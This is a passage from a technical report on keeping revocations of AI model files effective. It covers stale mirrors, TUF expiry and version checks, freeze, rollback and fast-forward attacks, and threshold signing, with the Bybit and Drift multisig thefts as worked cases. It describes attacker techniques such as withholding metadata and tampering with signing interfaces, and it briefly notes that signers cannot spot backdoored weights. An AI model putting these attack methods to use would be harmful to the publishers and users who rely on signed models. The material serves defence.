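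*Package Manager Mirroring* (2026), a survey of current tools, shows that much of this is now routine. Debian signs its index, and Fedora's package manager can fetch a list of mirrors and file checksums. The survey concludes that Debian's signatures make it unnecessary to trust mirrors, but that is true only of package contents. Users still have to trust a mirror to serve current packages.

### Asking several mirrors

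A verifier can reduce its dependence on one mirror by asking several and keeping the newest list with a valid signature. Suppose 3 of 10 mirrors are stale. One random query misses the notice 30% of the time. The probability that three queries to different mirrors all miss it is

3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/120,

or about 0.8%. A fourth query would be certain to find it.

The verifier should use the newest correctly signed list from the three chosen mirrors instead of taking a majority vote. One fresh mirror is enough, because only the producer can sign a newer list. At least two of the three mirrors are stale in 22 of the 120 possible selections, so a vote would give the wrong answer 18% of the time.

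This calculation assumes that the mirrors are independent, which they may not be. According to the website of IntelliRadar, a project that searches for malicious packages, two Chinese mirrors of Python packages redirect to other mirrors, Douban to Tencent's and BFSU to Tsinghua's. Someone who queried all four would get answers from only two. If all ten mirrors in the example copied from one regional server that was stale 30% of the time, querying three would miss the notice 30% of the time, the same as querying one.

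Extra queries also help little against an attacker who controls the network. If the connections are unencrypted, the attacker can answer every query with the same old list. HTTPS prevents the attacker from impersonating a mirror if the client checks the mirror's certificate, but Cappos and colleagues found one package manager that didn't. Even if the client does check, the attacker can block every mirror that has the new list and let through one that doesn't.

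Contacting more mirrors also gives more operators a chance to attack. CentOS spread each user's requests over many mirrors, which made freeze attacks harder but made it easier for a bad mirror to reach many computers and crash them by sending an endless file. Fedora let a mirror's administrator claim all the users in a range of internet addresses, even if the mirror was outside that range, so an attacker could have targeted one organisation.

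In 2008, openSUSE used mirrors only for packages and served the index itself. This arrangement would suit models well, because a revocation list may be a few kilobytes and the weights 100 GB. A producer could serve the list directly and leave the weights to mirrors. This would remove the mirror delay from the sum, but every verifier would then depend on the producer's server. Debian and Ubuntu had a similar central server for security updates. If it was unreachable, their package managers kept using whatever the mirrors offered, whereas openSUSE's stopped updating.

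### Whether a deletion reaches the copies

Producers and hubs often withdraw a file by deleting it. New files can reach mirrors within seconds, as a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, reached a Chinese mirror in a test described in Truffle Security's *Mirror Mirror on the Wall Secrets Leaked from Repos All*. But when PyPI, the main Python registry, removes a malicious package, it sends mirrors no formal notice, according to *IntelliRadar* (2024).

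Gu, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries*, compared six registries with 17 mirrors, mostly in China, over 12 months from January 2021. They defined "ghost packages" as packages that a registry had withdrawn but a mirror still served. Douban's Python mirror had 51,387 packages that PyPI no longer offered, and Tsinghua's had 32,616. Checks found no malware among these, but Aliyun's npm mirror still served versions of 1,210 packages that npm had marked as malicious.

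This happens partly because of how registries withdraw packages. Maven Central, the main Java registry, keeps a malicious package on its server but blocks requests for it. Two mirrors had copied the files without blocking requests for them, which left more than 200 ghost packages on each. npm deletes the malicious versions and publishes a harmless placeholder under the same name. A mirror that adds the placeholder without deleting anything will still serve the malware.

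Tsinghua's maintainers confirmed the problem and began fixing it, but *IntelliRadar* later found 781 malicious packages on their mirror and 168 on Tencent's. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) used mirrors as a malware archive, searching 23 of them for packages that the registries had removed. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found recent downloads of malicious packages that were absent from all 14 mirrors it checked, so clearing the well-known mirrors would not be enough.

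All these counts are for ordinary software, and mirrors of AI models may do better or worse. But companies can distribute models with several of the same tools, and the effect of a deletion depends on how each tool copies files:

| Kind of copy | What it copies | After the origin deletes a model |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror that only adds files | Everything new | The model stays |
| Exact mirror | The origin's current contents, in some cases with its signed metadata | The model disappears at the next sync |
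| Company proxy that fetches on request | Files that someone has asked for | The model stays until the proxy discards it |
| Copy in another container registry | Images, and with some software their signatures | Depends on the copying rule |
| Image stored on the server that runs the model | The whole image | The model stays and can still start |

The policies in the first two rows can differ by a single setting. Pulp, a program companies use to run internal mirrors, offers both. A direct link to a file can also bypass its withdrawal. CERT.at (2026) tested four Python tools that record the exact packages a project uses. One of them, uv, saved each file's address and did not check PyPI's index again, so it could still install malware that PyPI had removed.

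KServe, the platform that Kliukovkin measured, uses both fresh downloads and stored copies. If a company gives KServe an address on Hugging Face or in cloud storage, KServe normally downloads the model again for every new job, so deleting the model there stops the next job from starting. If the company packages the model as a container image, later jobs start quickly from a stored copy, which also lets a withdrawn model start after the registry has deleted it.

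Mirrors do not always copy signatures along with the files. Harbor, a container registry, copies an image's Sigstore signatures with the image, but a proxy that fetches on request has a model's separate signature file only if someone has asked for it. An outdated signature file can also make a genuine model fail verification. Suppose a producer revokes a stolen key and re-signs its old models, replacing each signature file with a new one of the same name. A company whose proxy has the new revocation list but the old signature file will reject the model.

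Debian's official mirroring tool avoids a similar problem by copying packages first and the index last, so the index never points to a file that hasn't arrived. A model mirror could likewise copy new signatures before the notice that revokes the old ones. Genuine models would keep working, but models signed by the thief would also work until the notice arrived, so the mirror should copy the notice right after the signatures.

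Some mirror operators add their own signatures. Another Debian tool, aptly, checks the original signature when it copies a repository, then signs the copy with the operator's key. If a company did this with models and its servers trusted only the company's key, the producer's revocation would not affect those servers until the company withdrew its own signature.

A producer that wants to reach as many copies as possible should publish a signed notice as well as delete the model, because a mirror that never deletes files will still copy new ones. The notice works wherever a verifier reads it, even if the model is still on the disk.

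### Which registry served the file

An administrator who finds a revoked model on a server will want to know which mirror supplied it, since that mirror may still be serving it to others. The model's signature doesn't show this. McCann (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that if a publisher signs a file through Sigstore and uploads it to two registries, both copies have identical signatures.

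McCann proposes that each registry add its own signature when it accepts a file, stating its identity and the time. A user's software would store the registry's key in advance and reject files from any other registry. None of the eight package systems in McCann's comparison, which include PyPI, npm and Docker's container format, requires all of this. NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET packages, comes closest, but its registry signatures are optional and it does not check them by default during installation.

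The registry's signature would show where the publisher uploaded the model, but not necessarily where the user downloaded it. McCann's design stores the signature inside the package, so an exact copy on a mirror would include it. The signature records only that the registry accepted the file on a certain date, so it would remain valid after the registry withdrew the file. To trace a bad copy to a particular mirror, the administrator would still need the company's own download records.

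## Expiry dates and version numbers that expose stale metadata

A publisher can include an expiry date and a version number in a signed revocation list so that a verifier can detect an old copy from any mirror. The expiry date limits how long a mirror can keep serving the same copy. The version number lets the verifier recognize a copy older than one it has already seen. The signature covers both, so a mirror can't change either without invalidating the signature.

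The Update Framework (TUF), which already delivers Sigstore's own keys, applies this idea to whole collections of files. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on Cappos and Samuel's research on Linux mirrors. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) presented the design and compared it with 16 existing update systems and variants. None of the 16 used signed files to show that their information was recent. Most relied on an encrypted connection to the server, or on nothing. An encrypted connection shows which server answered, but that doesn't help if the server is a stale mirror.

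### Four roles

Targets are the files that TUF delivers. A model producer could use its revocation list as a target, or it could use each model's small signature file. In the second case, the producer withdraws a model by publishing a new list of targets without that model's signature file. The weights can stay on ordinary mirrors because the signature file contains their hashes.

Four roles sign the metadata that describes the targets. Each has its own keys and its own file:

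| Role | What its file lists | Where the publisher keeps the keys | Suggested lifetime of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many must sign | Offline | Long, in some projects several years |
| Targets | The hash and size of every target | Offline | About the time until the next release |
| Snapshot | The current version number of all targets metadata | Offline, or on an automated system | Slightly longer than the time between changes to the targets metadata |
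| Timestamp | The version and hash of the current snapshot | On an automated system | Short, often days |

The lifetimes come from Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot the "release" file. The timestamp file needs a new signature at least every few days, even when nothing has changed, so in practice a program signs it with a key on a networked computer. The design gives this exposed key very little power.

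The targets role can also delegate signing authority. A hub could let IBM's keys sign only for files under "ibm/", and later revoke that authority by signing new metadata that omits the delegation.

### What the client checks, in order

The specification published by The Update Framework sets out these steps:

1. The client records the time and uses it for every expiry check in this update, so a file can't expire halfway through.
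2. It loads the root file that came with the software.
3. It updates the root one version at a time. A client with version 4 asks for version 5, then 6, until the server has no more. It accepts version 5 only if enough of the keys in version 4 and enough of the keys in version 5 have signed it, which stops an attacker from substituting new keys. The number must be exactly one higher, which stops a rollback. The last root file must not have expired, which limits a freeze.
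4. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature. A lower version number than before, for either the timestamp or the snapshot it names, indicates a rollback. A past expiry date indicates a freeze.
5. It fetches the snapshot, whose hash and version must match the timestamp file. This stops an attacker from combining files from different dates. The client then checks the signature and expiry date, and confirms that no targets metadata has gone back a version or disappeared.
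6. It fetches the targets metadata and checks the hash, version, signature and expiry date in the same way.
7. It downloads the target, stopping at the listed size so that a mirror can't send an endless file, and compares the hash.

The root and timestamp files, which are downloaded first, have no listed size, so each project sets its own limit. Morphir, an open-source programming toolkit, allows 64 KiB for each.

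Step 3 lets a publisher replace a stolen key without asking users to install anything by hand. After a break-in in 2008, Fedora had to use the old key, which the attacker might have held, to sign the package that delivered the new one. TUF also uses old keys to authenticate new ones, but it can require signatures from several old keys, so that an attacker who has stolen only one can't introduce a new key.

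In step 4, the client stops without an error if the timestamp file has the same version as the stored one. The specification puts this comparison before the expiry check. In a freeze attack the mirror keeps sending the same file, so a client that followed only the numbered steps would stop at each attempt and never report a problem. A separate rule forbids clients to trust expired files, so the client also has to check the expiry date on its stored copy.

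### How long a freeze can last

Suppose a producer publishes a revocation at time R, and each timestamp file lasts for a period E. The producer signed its last timestamp file for the old state no later than R, so that file expires no later than R + E. Until it expires, an attacker can use it to make a verifier accept the old state as current. After that, the attacker would need a newer timestamp file, and every newer one leads the verifier to the revocation.

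Two further delays depend on the verifier. Its clock may be slow by some amount c, and it may keep using an earlier decision for a time d before it checks again. A revoked model can therefore stay in use until

R + E + c + d.

This table gives the limit in hours after the producer publishes the revocation:

| | E = 1 day | E = 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| The last old timestamp file expires | 24 h | 168 h |
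| The verifier's clock is also 10 minutes slow | 24 h 10 min | 168 h 10 min |
| The server also waits up to an hour between checks | 25 h 10 min | 169 h 10 min |
| The server instead checks only at a restart every two weeks | 360 h 10 min | 504 h 10 min |

Shortening E from a week to a day cuts the limit by 85% for the server that checks every hour, but by only 29% for the one that waits for a restart. When the old file expires, the verifier can detect only that its information is too old, not that the key was stolen. The verifier's owner must therefore decide in advance whether it should refuse the model at that point.

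Signing more often doesn't shorten the freeze by much. If the producer signs a new timestamp file every hour, the last old one is at most an hour old at R, so the freeze ends at most an hour sooner.

Ordinary mirrors limit how short E can be. Samuel and colleagues put the minimum at one to two days for mirrors that synchronise once a day. The timestamp file must stay valid for at least the time between signings plus the delay at each stage of copying. With hourly signing, a daily mirror and the 12-hour company cache from the earlier example, E must be at least 1 + 24 + 12 = 37 hours. If E were one day, verifiers would regularly reject files from honest mirrors. A producer can avoid this by serving the small timestamp file directly over an encrypted connection and leaving everything else to mirrors.

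Publishers also want time to repair a broken signing job before their metadata expires. On 9 June, the repository status page of Thomson Reuters (2026) showed that the next signing was due on 10 June and the timestamp file would expire on 16 June. The job could fail for six days before any user saw an error, but an attacker could keep a verifier on old metadata for up to a week.

One of Sigstore's older client libraries didn't check for new metadata until its stored timestamp file expired, about once a week, because users had complained about constant downloads. As a result, it routinely relied on metadata that could be about a week out of date. Sigstore's developers said newer clients should check every time.

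### What an attacker gains from each key

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys. In this table, stealing a role means getting enough of its keys to sign for it. The attacker must also be able to answer the verifier's requests, for instance by running a mirror.

| Stolen role | Forged model | Longer freeze | Mixture of old and new metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
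| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires, whichever is first | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
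| Root | Yes | Without limit | Yes |

A thief with the timestamp key can sign a new timestamp file each day and point it to the old snapshot. The verifier accepts the file because its date is recent, and misses any newer revocations until the old snapshot expires. To get a forged model accepted, the thief would also need targets metadata containing the forgery's hash, which can't be validly signed with the timestamp key.

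On Thomson Reuters' page, the snapshot was due to expire on 18 June 2026, the root on 4 June 2027 and the targets metadata on 8 June 2027. An attacker with only the timestamp key could have hidden a revocation published on 9 June 2026 for nine days, but one who also had the snapshot key could have hidden it for almost a year. The page lists both roles as using an online key, so a single break-in might have exposed both.

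The "No" for a stolen targets key holds only if the thief can't get the snapshot and timestamp roles to sign. If a program automatically signs a snapshot of whatever targets metadata arrives, a thief who can upload a file to the repository doesn't need the snapshot or timestamp keys. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

The publisher can replace any of these keys, except a stolen root key, by signing a new root file. But a mirror can also withhold that file, so a frozen verifier may keep trusting a stolen timestamp key until another file expires.

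### Fast-forward attacks

The defence against rollback exposes verifiers to a *fast-forward attack*. Suppose the producer's current timestamp file is version 130, and an attacker who briefly controls the timestamp key signs version 1,000,000,000. Any verifier that accepts this file stores its version number. After the producer recovers and publishes version 131, the verifier rejects it as a rollback, along with every later revocation.

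To recover, the producer signs a new root file that lists new timestamp and snapshot keys. When either key changes, the client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the false version numbers. It will then accept version 131. Deleting the files doesn't let an attacker replay old timestamp files, because the client no longer trusts the key that signed them.

The producer has to change the keys even if the attacker only misused the signing server and never copied them, because clients delete the false version numbers only when the keys change. A producer that designed its own numbered revocation list would need a similar reset. Without one, an attacker could use a single false list to permanently stop verifiers from accepting genuine ones.

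### Proof of good standing

Instead of issuing revocation notices, a publisher can also regularly renew its evidence that a key or model is still good. Rivest argued for this approach in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* in 1998. Whoever accepts a signature bears the risk if it is bad, so they should decide how recent the evidence must be. A badge reader on the door of a sensitive room may need proof from the past day that someone still works for the company, which a weekly revocation list can't supply. Rivest wanted the signer to fetch the evidence and present it with the signature. The simplest evidence would be a newly issued certificate.

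Rivest handled stolen keys separately. An owner would register a key with a bureau, which would listen for messages signed with that key and declaring it compromised. If none had arrived, the bureau would issue a dated "certificate of health". The certificate shows that nobody has reported a theft, so a thief could also get one if nobody had noticed the theft.

*Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update* (Naor and Nissim, 1998) proposes a way to renew every certificate with one common message. TUF's timestamp file works similarly, since one signature renews the whole repository. *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”* (McDaniel and Rubin, 2001) defends revocation lists, finding them the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some settings.

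Websites adopted part of Rivest's plan. In OCSP stapling, a web server regularly fetches a signed statement from the certificate authority that its certificate is still valid. The server sends this statement to each visitor with the certificate, so the visitor's browser doesn't have to contact the authority. This helps only if the browser requires the statement, because a thief with a revoked certificate can leave it out. Short-lived certificates avoid that problem because the certificate itself serves as recent evidence of its validity.

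Renewed evidence suits websites better than models because the web server takes part in every connection. A company may keep a model on disk for a year and reload it without involving the producer. The company would have to fetch the new evidence itself, much as it would fetch a revocation list.

Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that Sigstore accepts signatures whose certificates have since expired so that signers don't have to re-sign their files periodically. But periodic re-signing would have given producers a regular opportunity to let a bad model's signature lapse.

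TUF gives the verifier less say over how recent a file must be than Rivest wanted. In the 2010 format, each file carried its creation time, so a cautious verifier could have rejected anything more than six hours old. The current format requires an expiry date but not a creation time. A verifier can't work out a file's age from its expiry date unless it knows how long the publisher's files are valid.

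### Wrong clocks and first installations

A verifier whose clock is two weeks slow will accept metadata for two weeks after it expires. An attacker who can set the clock can therefore extend a freeze at will, and Samuel and colleagues warned that an insecure connection to a time server would allow this. A fast clock can make valid metadata look expired. If E is one day, a clock 25 hours ahead does this to every timestamp file.

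Nobody has found a universal remedy for wrong clocks. Version 2.0.0 of the Uptane standard (2022), which adapts TUF for vehicles, removed Uptane's own time server so that manufacturers could choose any reliable time source. TUF's specification still lists a mode for users with wrong clocks as an open question. A verifier can store the latest time it has seen and reject any earlier time, but this doesn't help if its clock was slow from the start.

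A newly installed verifier has no stored version numbers, so it can't detect a rollback. The expiry check still works, so an attacker can show the verifier the old state only until R + E. After its first update, the verifier has stored the current version numbers of all the targets metadata, including metadata for models it has never downloaded. It can then detect an old version of a model even if it first installs that model a year later.

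A new verifier set up from an old installer may start with a root file that is several versions old. It then has to fetch every later version, so the publisher must keep them all available. Retired root keys also remain dangerous, because an attacker who stole enough of the version 1 keys could sign a false version 2, and any verifier starting from version 1 might accept it. The publisher needs to destroy those keys or protect them for as long as people use the old installer.

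### Sites without an internet connection

Some companies run models on networks with no outside connection. For these, GitHub describes using an online machine to download the signed build records and trusted Sigstore keys, so that signatures can be checked offline. Later changes don't reach the offline verifier until someone brings in new files.

If staff bring in a producer's TUF metadata once a week and each timestamp file lasts a day, the site will have expired metadata for at least six days out of seven. Each timestamp file has to last longer than the time between deliveries.

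The company can instead run its own TUF repository inside the network. Petrov (2026) describes a private repository that distributes Sigstore's keys and settings. An internal server can then renew the timestamp file every hour, but the file's date shows only when that server last signed it. Verifiers will see a timestamp from the past hour even if nobody has brought in a new copy of the producer's revocation list for a month. The company would also need to keep and check the producer's own expiry date.

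### When the publisher fails to renew

A verifier can't tell from expired metadata whether an attacker is withholding the new version or the publisher forgot to sign one. In late 2022, a Docker customer posted *Unable to sign images with error* on the company's forum. The customer had used Docker Content Trust, a TUF-based system for signing container images, for several years. On 28 October, their uploads were failing because the targets metadata had expired on 6 October, and adding a new signing key didn't help.

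People usually sign targets and root metadata by hand, perhaps once a year, so they can easily forget to renew it. Thomson Reuters' schedule opens the signing period for both files 60 days before they expire. Sigstore's publishing job stops if it finds an expired file. It also uploads the timestamp file last, so a client that downloads a new timestamp file can always fetch the files it leads to.

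Docker Content Trust later had a more serious expiry problem. Docker (2025) announced in July that the oldest signing certificates for its official images would begin to expire on 8 August. Docker's client never refreshed its stored copies, so replacing the certificates was impractical. Downloads would start to fail, but only for users who had turned on signature checking, and the official workaround was to turn it off. The disruption was limited because fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub used the feature.

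Docker has since decided to permanently shut down the signing service on 8 December 2026. To warn remaining users, it scheduled four outages of about four hours each in July and August. Docker can't re-sign other publishers' images, so those publishers have to move to another signing tool themselves.

Sigstore's repository has broken builds for a different reason, when Sigstore published a new root file that versions of its cosign tool before 2.2.0 couldn't read. In the bug report *"Generate builder" and "Run sigstore/cosign-installer" steps failing with error*, users described failures across all their builds, and they had to upgrade cosign. A producer that relies on TUF to deliver urgent revocations therefore needs to test each new root file with the old clients its users still run.

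Verifiers can also fail to enforce an expiry date. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787*, versions of the sigstore-go library before 1.2.1 didn't check whether a self-managed signing key was within its validity period when someone used it to sign. An attacker with an expired key could sign files that the library accepted.

### Why Sigstore's TUF repository cannot revoke a model

Sigstore uses TUF to deliver trusted_root.json, which contains the keys and certificates that clients need to check Sigstore's certificate authority and logs. When Sigstore revokes one of these keys, a mirror that serves old metadata can keep clients from seeing the change only until that metadata expires.

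The trusted_root.json file has no entries for producers or models. If someone takes over a producer's account and signs a malicious model, every key in the file is still correct and current. Sigstore could withdraw only its own keys, but doing so would invalidate other producers' signatures too.

Sigstore leaves this kind of revocation to each verifier's policy and blocklist. It also mentions a proposal, TAP 18, to combine Sigstore identities with a TUF repository for the software itself. Under such a scheme, a hub's targets role could name IBM's account as the signer for IBM's models. If someone took over the account, the hub could publish new metadata that no longer lists it, and the limit of R + E would apply to the models as well as to Sigstore's keys.

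The size of the snapshot could be a problem for a large hub. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI with a separate delegation for each of more than 8,000 libraries. Its snapshot was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, and changed whenever a developer released a new version. At the same uncompressed size per entry, a hub with a million separately delegated models would need a snapshot of about 190 MB. The current specification allows a repository to make the snapshot much smaller by leaving out hashes and sizes and grouping many targets under one delegation. A single producer with a few dozen models could use the simple version, without either change.

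## Splitting signing power among several key holders

Expiring metadata limits how long a verifier can miss a revocation, but a thief with a producer's only signing key can forge releases until the revocation notice arrives. *Threshold signing* requires at least t of n key holders to approve a release. If the rule is three of five, a thief who copies two keys can't sign anything that a verifier will accept.

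### Several signatures or one shared key

The simplest version is a *multi-signature* rule. Each holder has an ordinary key pair and signs the same file. The verifier stores all five public keys and accepts the file if at least three holders have signed it. The verifier must count each holder only once, or a thief could produce all three signatures with one stolen key. TUF uses this method, which needs no new cryptography and lets anyone see which holders signed. But every verifier has to be configured with the rule, and needs a new list of keys whenever a holder leaves.

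A true *threshold signature* has only one public key. Each holder keeps a share of the matching private key, and any three can use their shares to produce one ordinary signature. The verifier doesn't need to know about the holders, which would suit model-signing tools that check one signature against one key. The signature doesn't reveal who took part, so the group needs its own records to investigate a forgery.

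### How FROST makes a signature

FROST is a threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. The document represents the consensus of an internet research group and is not a formal standard.

The private key is a secret number s. To require three signers, the group hides s in a polynomial with two random coefficients, a and b:

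f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Holder 1 gets the share f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, which is f(0). Any two points are consistent with every possible value of s, so two holders together learn nothing about it.

Suppose s = 7, a = 2 and b = 1. The five shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Holders 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 22 = 7. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which holders take part, so holders 2, 3 and 4 would use 6, −8 and 3 instead. Real shares are numbers of about 250 bits, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime.

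The public key is PK = s · G, calculated in the same way as for the eMudhra keys. In FROST, the holders sign without ever putting s back together:

1. In round one, each signer i picks two random secret numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, called nonces. The signer sends the points Uᵢ = uᵢ · G and Vᵢ = vᵢ · G to a coordinator.
2. In round two, the coordinator sends the message and the full list of points to every signer. Each signer hashes these together with the public key and each participant's number to get a "binding factor" ρᵢ for every participant. All the signers then calculate the same point R, the sum of Uᵢ + ρᵢ · Vᵢ over all signers, and the same challenge c, a hash of R, PK and the message. Each one returns zᵢ = uᵢ + ρᵢvᵢ + c · λᵢ · f(i), where λᵢ is the signer's multiplier.
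3. The coordinator adds the three responses to get z. The finished signature is the pair (R, z).
4. A verifier recalculates c and checks that z · G = R + c · PK.

The check succeeds because the terms λᵢ · f(i) add up to s, so z is what one signer with the whole key would have calculated. The nonces hide each share from the coordinator, which therefore needs no secrets. The binding factors tie each response to one message and one group of signers, which prevents a forgery attack that worked on earlier threshold schemes. Reusing nonces would expose the signer's share, just as it would expose the private key in ECDSA.

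If one signer drops out or sends a bad response, the signing attempt fails. The coordinator can identify a bad response by checking it against that signer's public value, f(i) · G, and start again with another key holder in their place.

The group also has to create the shares safely. A "trusted dealer" can generate the key s, split it into shares and delete it, but the dealer's computer briefly holds the whole key. A bug there could ruin every share at once, much as one faulty script weakened eight eMudhra keys. The holders can instead generate the key jointly so that no computer ever has all of it. Connolly and colleagues allow either method but specify only the one that uses a dealer.

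### Which schemes fit model-signing keys

FROST doesn't work with the model-signing library's current keys. The library signs with ECDSA, as shown by its source code quoted in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* by hsiangjenli. FROST's P-256 version uses one of the library's curves but produces Schnorr signatures, which an ECDSA verifier would reject. FROST's Ed25519 version produces signatures that ordinary Ed25519 verifiers accept, but the library doesn't take Ed25519 keys.

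This could change, because Sigstore already supports Ed25519 in its general-purpose signing library, and Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes work that lets Sigstore's clients use other approved algorithms instead of P-256.

Threshold versions of ECDSA also exist, but they are more complicated than threshold Schnorr, in which the key holders can add their responses together. An ECDSA signature contains (h + r·d) / k, where the private key d and the nonce k are both secret, so the key holders have to multiply and divide shared secrets without revealing them. The library can already sign through PKCS #11, the usual interface to signing hardware. A threshold ECDSA service that offered this interface could in principle replace the hardware, and users would verify models as before.

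A producer that wants a threshold today can more easily publish three signature files and give users a script that checks each one against a different holder's key. It should store these files outside the model's directory, because the library hashes everything in that directory by default.

### Post-quantum schemes and NIST

A large quantum computer could break both FROST and ECDSA. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard from the US standards agency NIST, is designed to resist such a computer, but splitting its key is harder. Three ordinary ML-DSA signatures would still satisfy a multi-signature rule. Each is a few kilobytes, which is trivial beside 100 GB of weights.

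Threshold versions of post-quantum signature schemes are at the proposal stage. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* lists Mithril, a threshold form of ML-DSA, and Hermine, which follows a different design called Raccoon. Verifiers would need new software for Hermine, but not for Mithril if its signatures pass as ordinary ML-DSA.

NIST opened its formal collection of threshold schemes in January 2026 with the final *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). The call covers threshold versions of NIST's own algorithms as well as other schemes. Teams must present a preview before they submit a full package with a specification, working code and test results. According to NIST, 23 teams submitted 26 previews in the first round (*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, 2026), and the third and last round, with 24 talks, ended on 13 October. Analysis of the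 full packages comes later, so a producer choosing a scheme in late 2026 has no NIST threshold standard to follow. NIST still lists its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft from 2022.

### Three of five, in numbers

Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each key, and that each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the group needs a signature. If all these events are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three of the five keys is

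10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00099%.

Signing fails if at least three holders are unavailable, and the same formula with 0.05 gives about 0.12%. Other thresholds give different trade-offs:

| Approvals needed | An attacker can forge | Signing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single key, one holder | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.098% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00099% | 0.12% |
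| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 23% |

Requiring three of five key holders to sign makes forgery about 1,000 times less likely than with a single key, and failure to sign about 43 times less likely. Requiring all five would make forgery even harder, but the group would be unable to sign almost a quarter of the time.

Splitting signing power protects against the permanent loss of a key as well as a holder's temporary absence. Shyft's *Operational Signing Keys* records that the software project lost the only recoverable copy of its root key in 2026 when an encrypted backup became unreadable. The project had to create a new root, although nothing had been stolen. If any three of five keys had been enough to sign, the project could have lost two and still signed their replacements.

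### Sigstore's five holders and the independence assumption

Sigstore protects its own root of trust by requiring signatures from three of five key holders. Each holder signs separately, as in TUF. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) introduced the first five holders, whom the project chose from its community. The role rotates among people at different companies and universities, and each holder keeps a key on a YubiKey, a small hardware device that signs without releasing the key.

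Sigstore expects key holders to sign two or three times a year and to be available for unexpected signings. Those who go on a long trip should take the device or warn the others. At each signing, holders read an explanation of the proposed change, review the changed files, run the signing tool and submit their signatures.

These arrangements make the five keys more independent, but not completely. Two of the first five holders worked for Red Hat, so a break-in there could expose both keys, and the attacker would then need only one of the other three. If the chance of both being exposed this way were 1%, the chance of forgery would rise from 0.001% to about 0.03%. With three holders at one company, it would be 1%, the same as for a single key. These figures assume that breaking into the company is enough to get its employees' keys, but keeping the keys on hardware devices makes them much harder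 to get.

The holders also use the same type of hardware. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) disclosed that a flaw in a supplier's code could let an attacker extract ECDSA keys from older YubiKeys, but only with specialised equipment and physical possession of each device. So one flaw could affect every holder, but an attacker would still have to steal three devices from people in different places.

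A remotely exploitable flaw would be worse. If the holders all install the same signing program, a malicious update could misuse all five keys. If the chance of this is 0.1%, the total chance of forgery is about 0.101%, roughly 100 times the figure for independent keys, and adding more holders would hardly change it. Having some holders use a different device or an independently written program would help more.

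If every key holder approves whatever file a shared build system produces, an attacker who controls that system can meet the signing threshold without stealing any keys.

### Bybit's signers and what their screens showed

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although its wallet required three signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the theft. The signers used a website run by another company, Safe, to prepare and approve transfers. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and changed the website's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.

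When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the altered code replaced it with a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signer's device signed this transaction, and the code then restored the original details for the next signer to see. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft, but copies remained in the signers' browsers.

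The signers could have caught the change on their wallet devices, but not easily. The most important difference was an operation code of 1 instead of the 0 used for a simple transfer, shown next to a long string of unreadable data. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same code a month earlier. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet limited to the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, and an independent service to check each transaction against fixed rules.

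In April 2026, attackers stole about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform. BlockSec (2026) reports that the attackers misled two of the five members of Drift's security council, which was enough to take control. Those two members had signed the transactions in advance, in a form that never expired. On Drift's network, a signed transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*.

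When key holders sign a model file separately, their signatures stay valid even if the team later rejects that release. If three signatures are required and two holders have already signed, an attacker needs only one more. Holders should therefore sign only the final version, or sign a statement with a deadline that verifiers enforce. FROST, a threshold signature scheme, reduces this risk because each holder's partial signature can be used only in the signing session it was made for.

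### What a signer can check in a large model

Sigstore's key holders review a short text file of keys and certificates. A model's signers approve a list of file names and hashes, and they can't tell from the hashes or the weights whether the model has a backdoor.

Each signer can check that they are signing the right files by hashing the model on their own computer and comparing the result with the manifest. This helps only if the signers get their copies from different places, because an attacker who has altered the weights in a shared storage account will fool them all. The training system should record the hash when it writes the final weights, and the people who test the model should record the hash of the version they tested. The signers can then check that both match the manifest.

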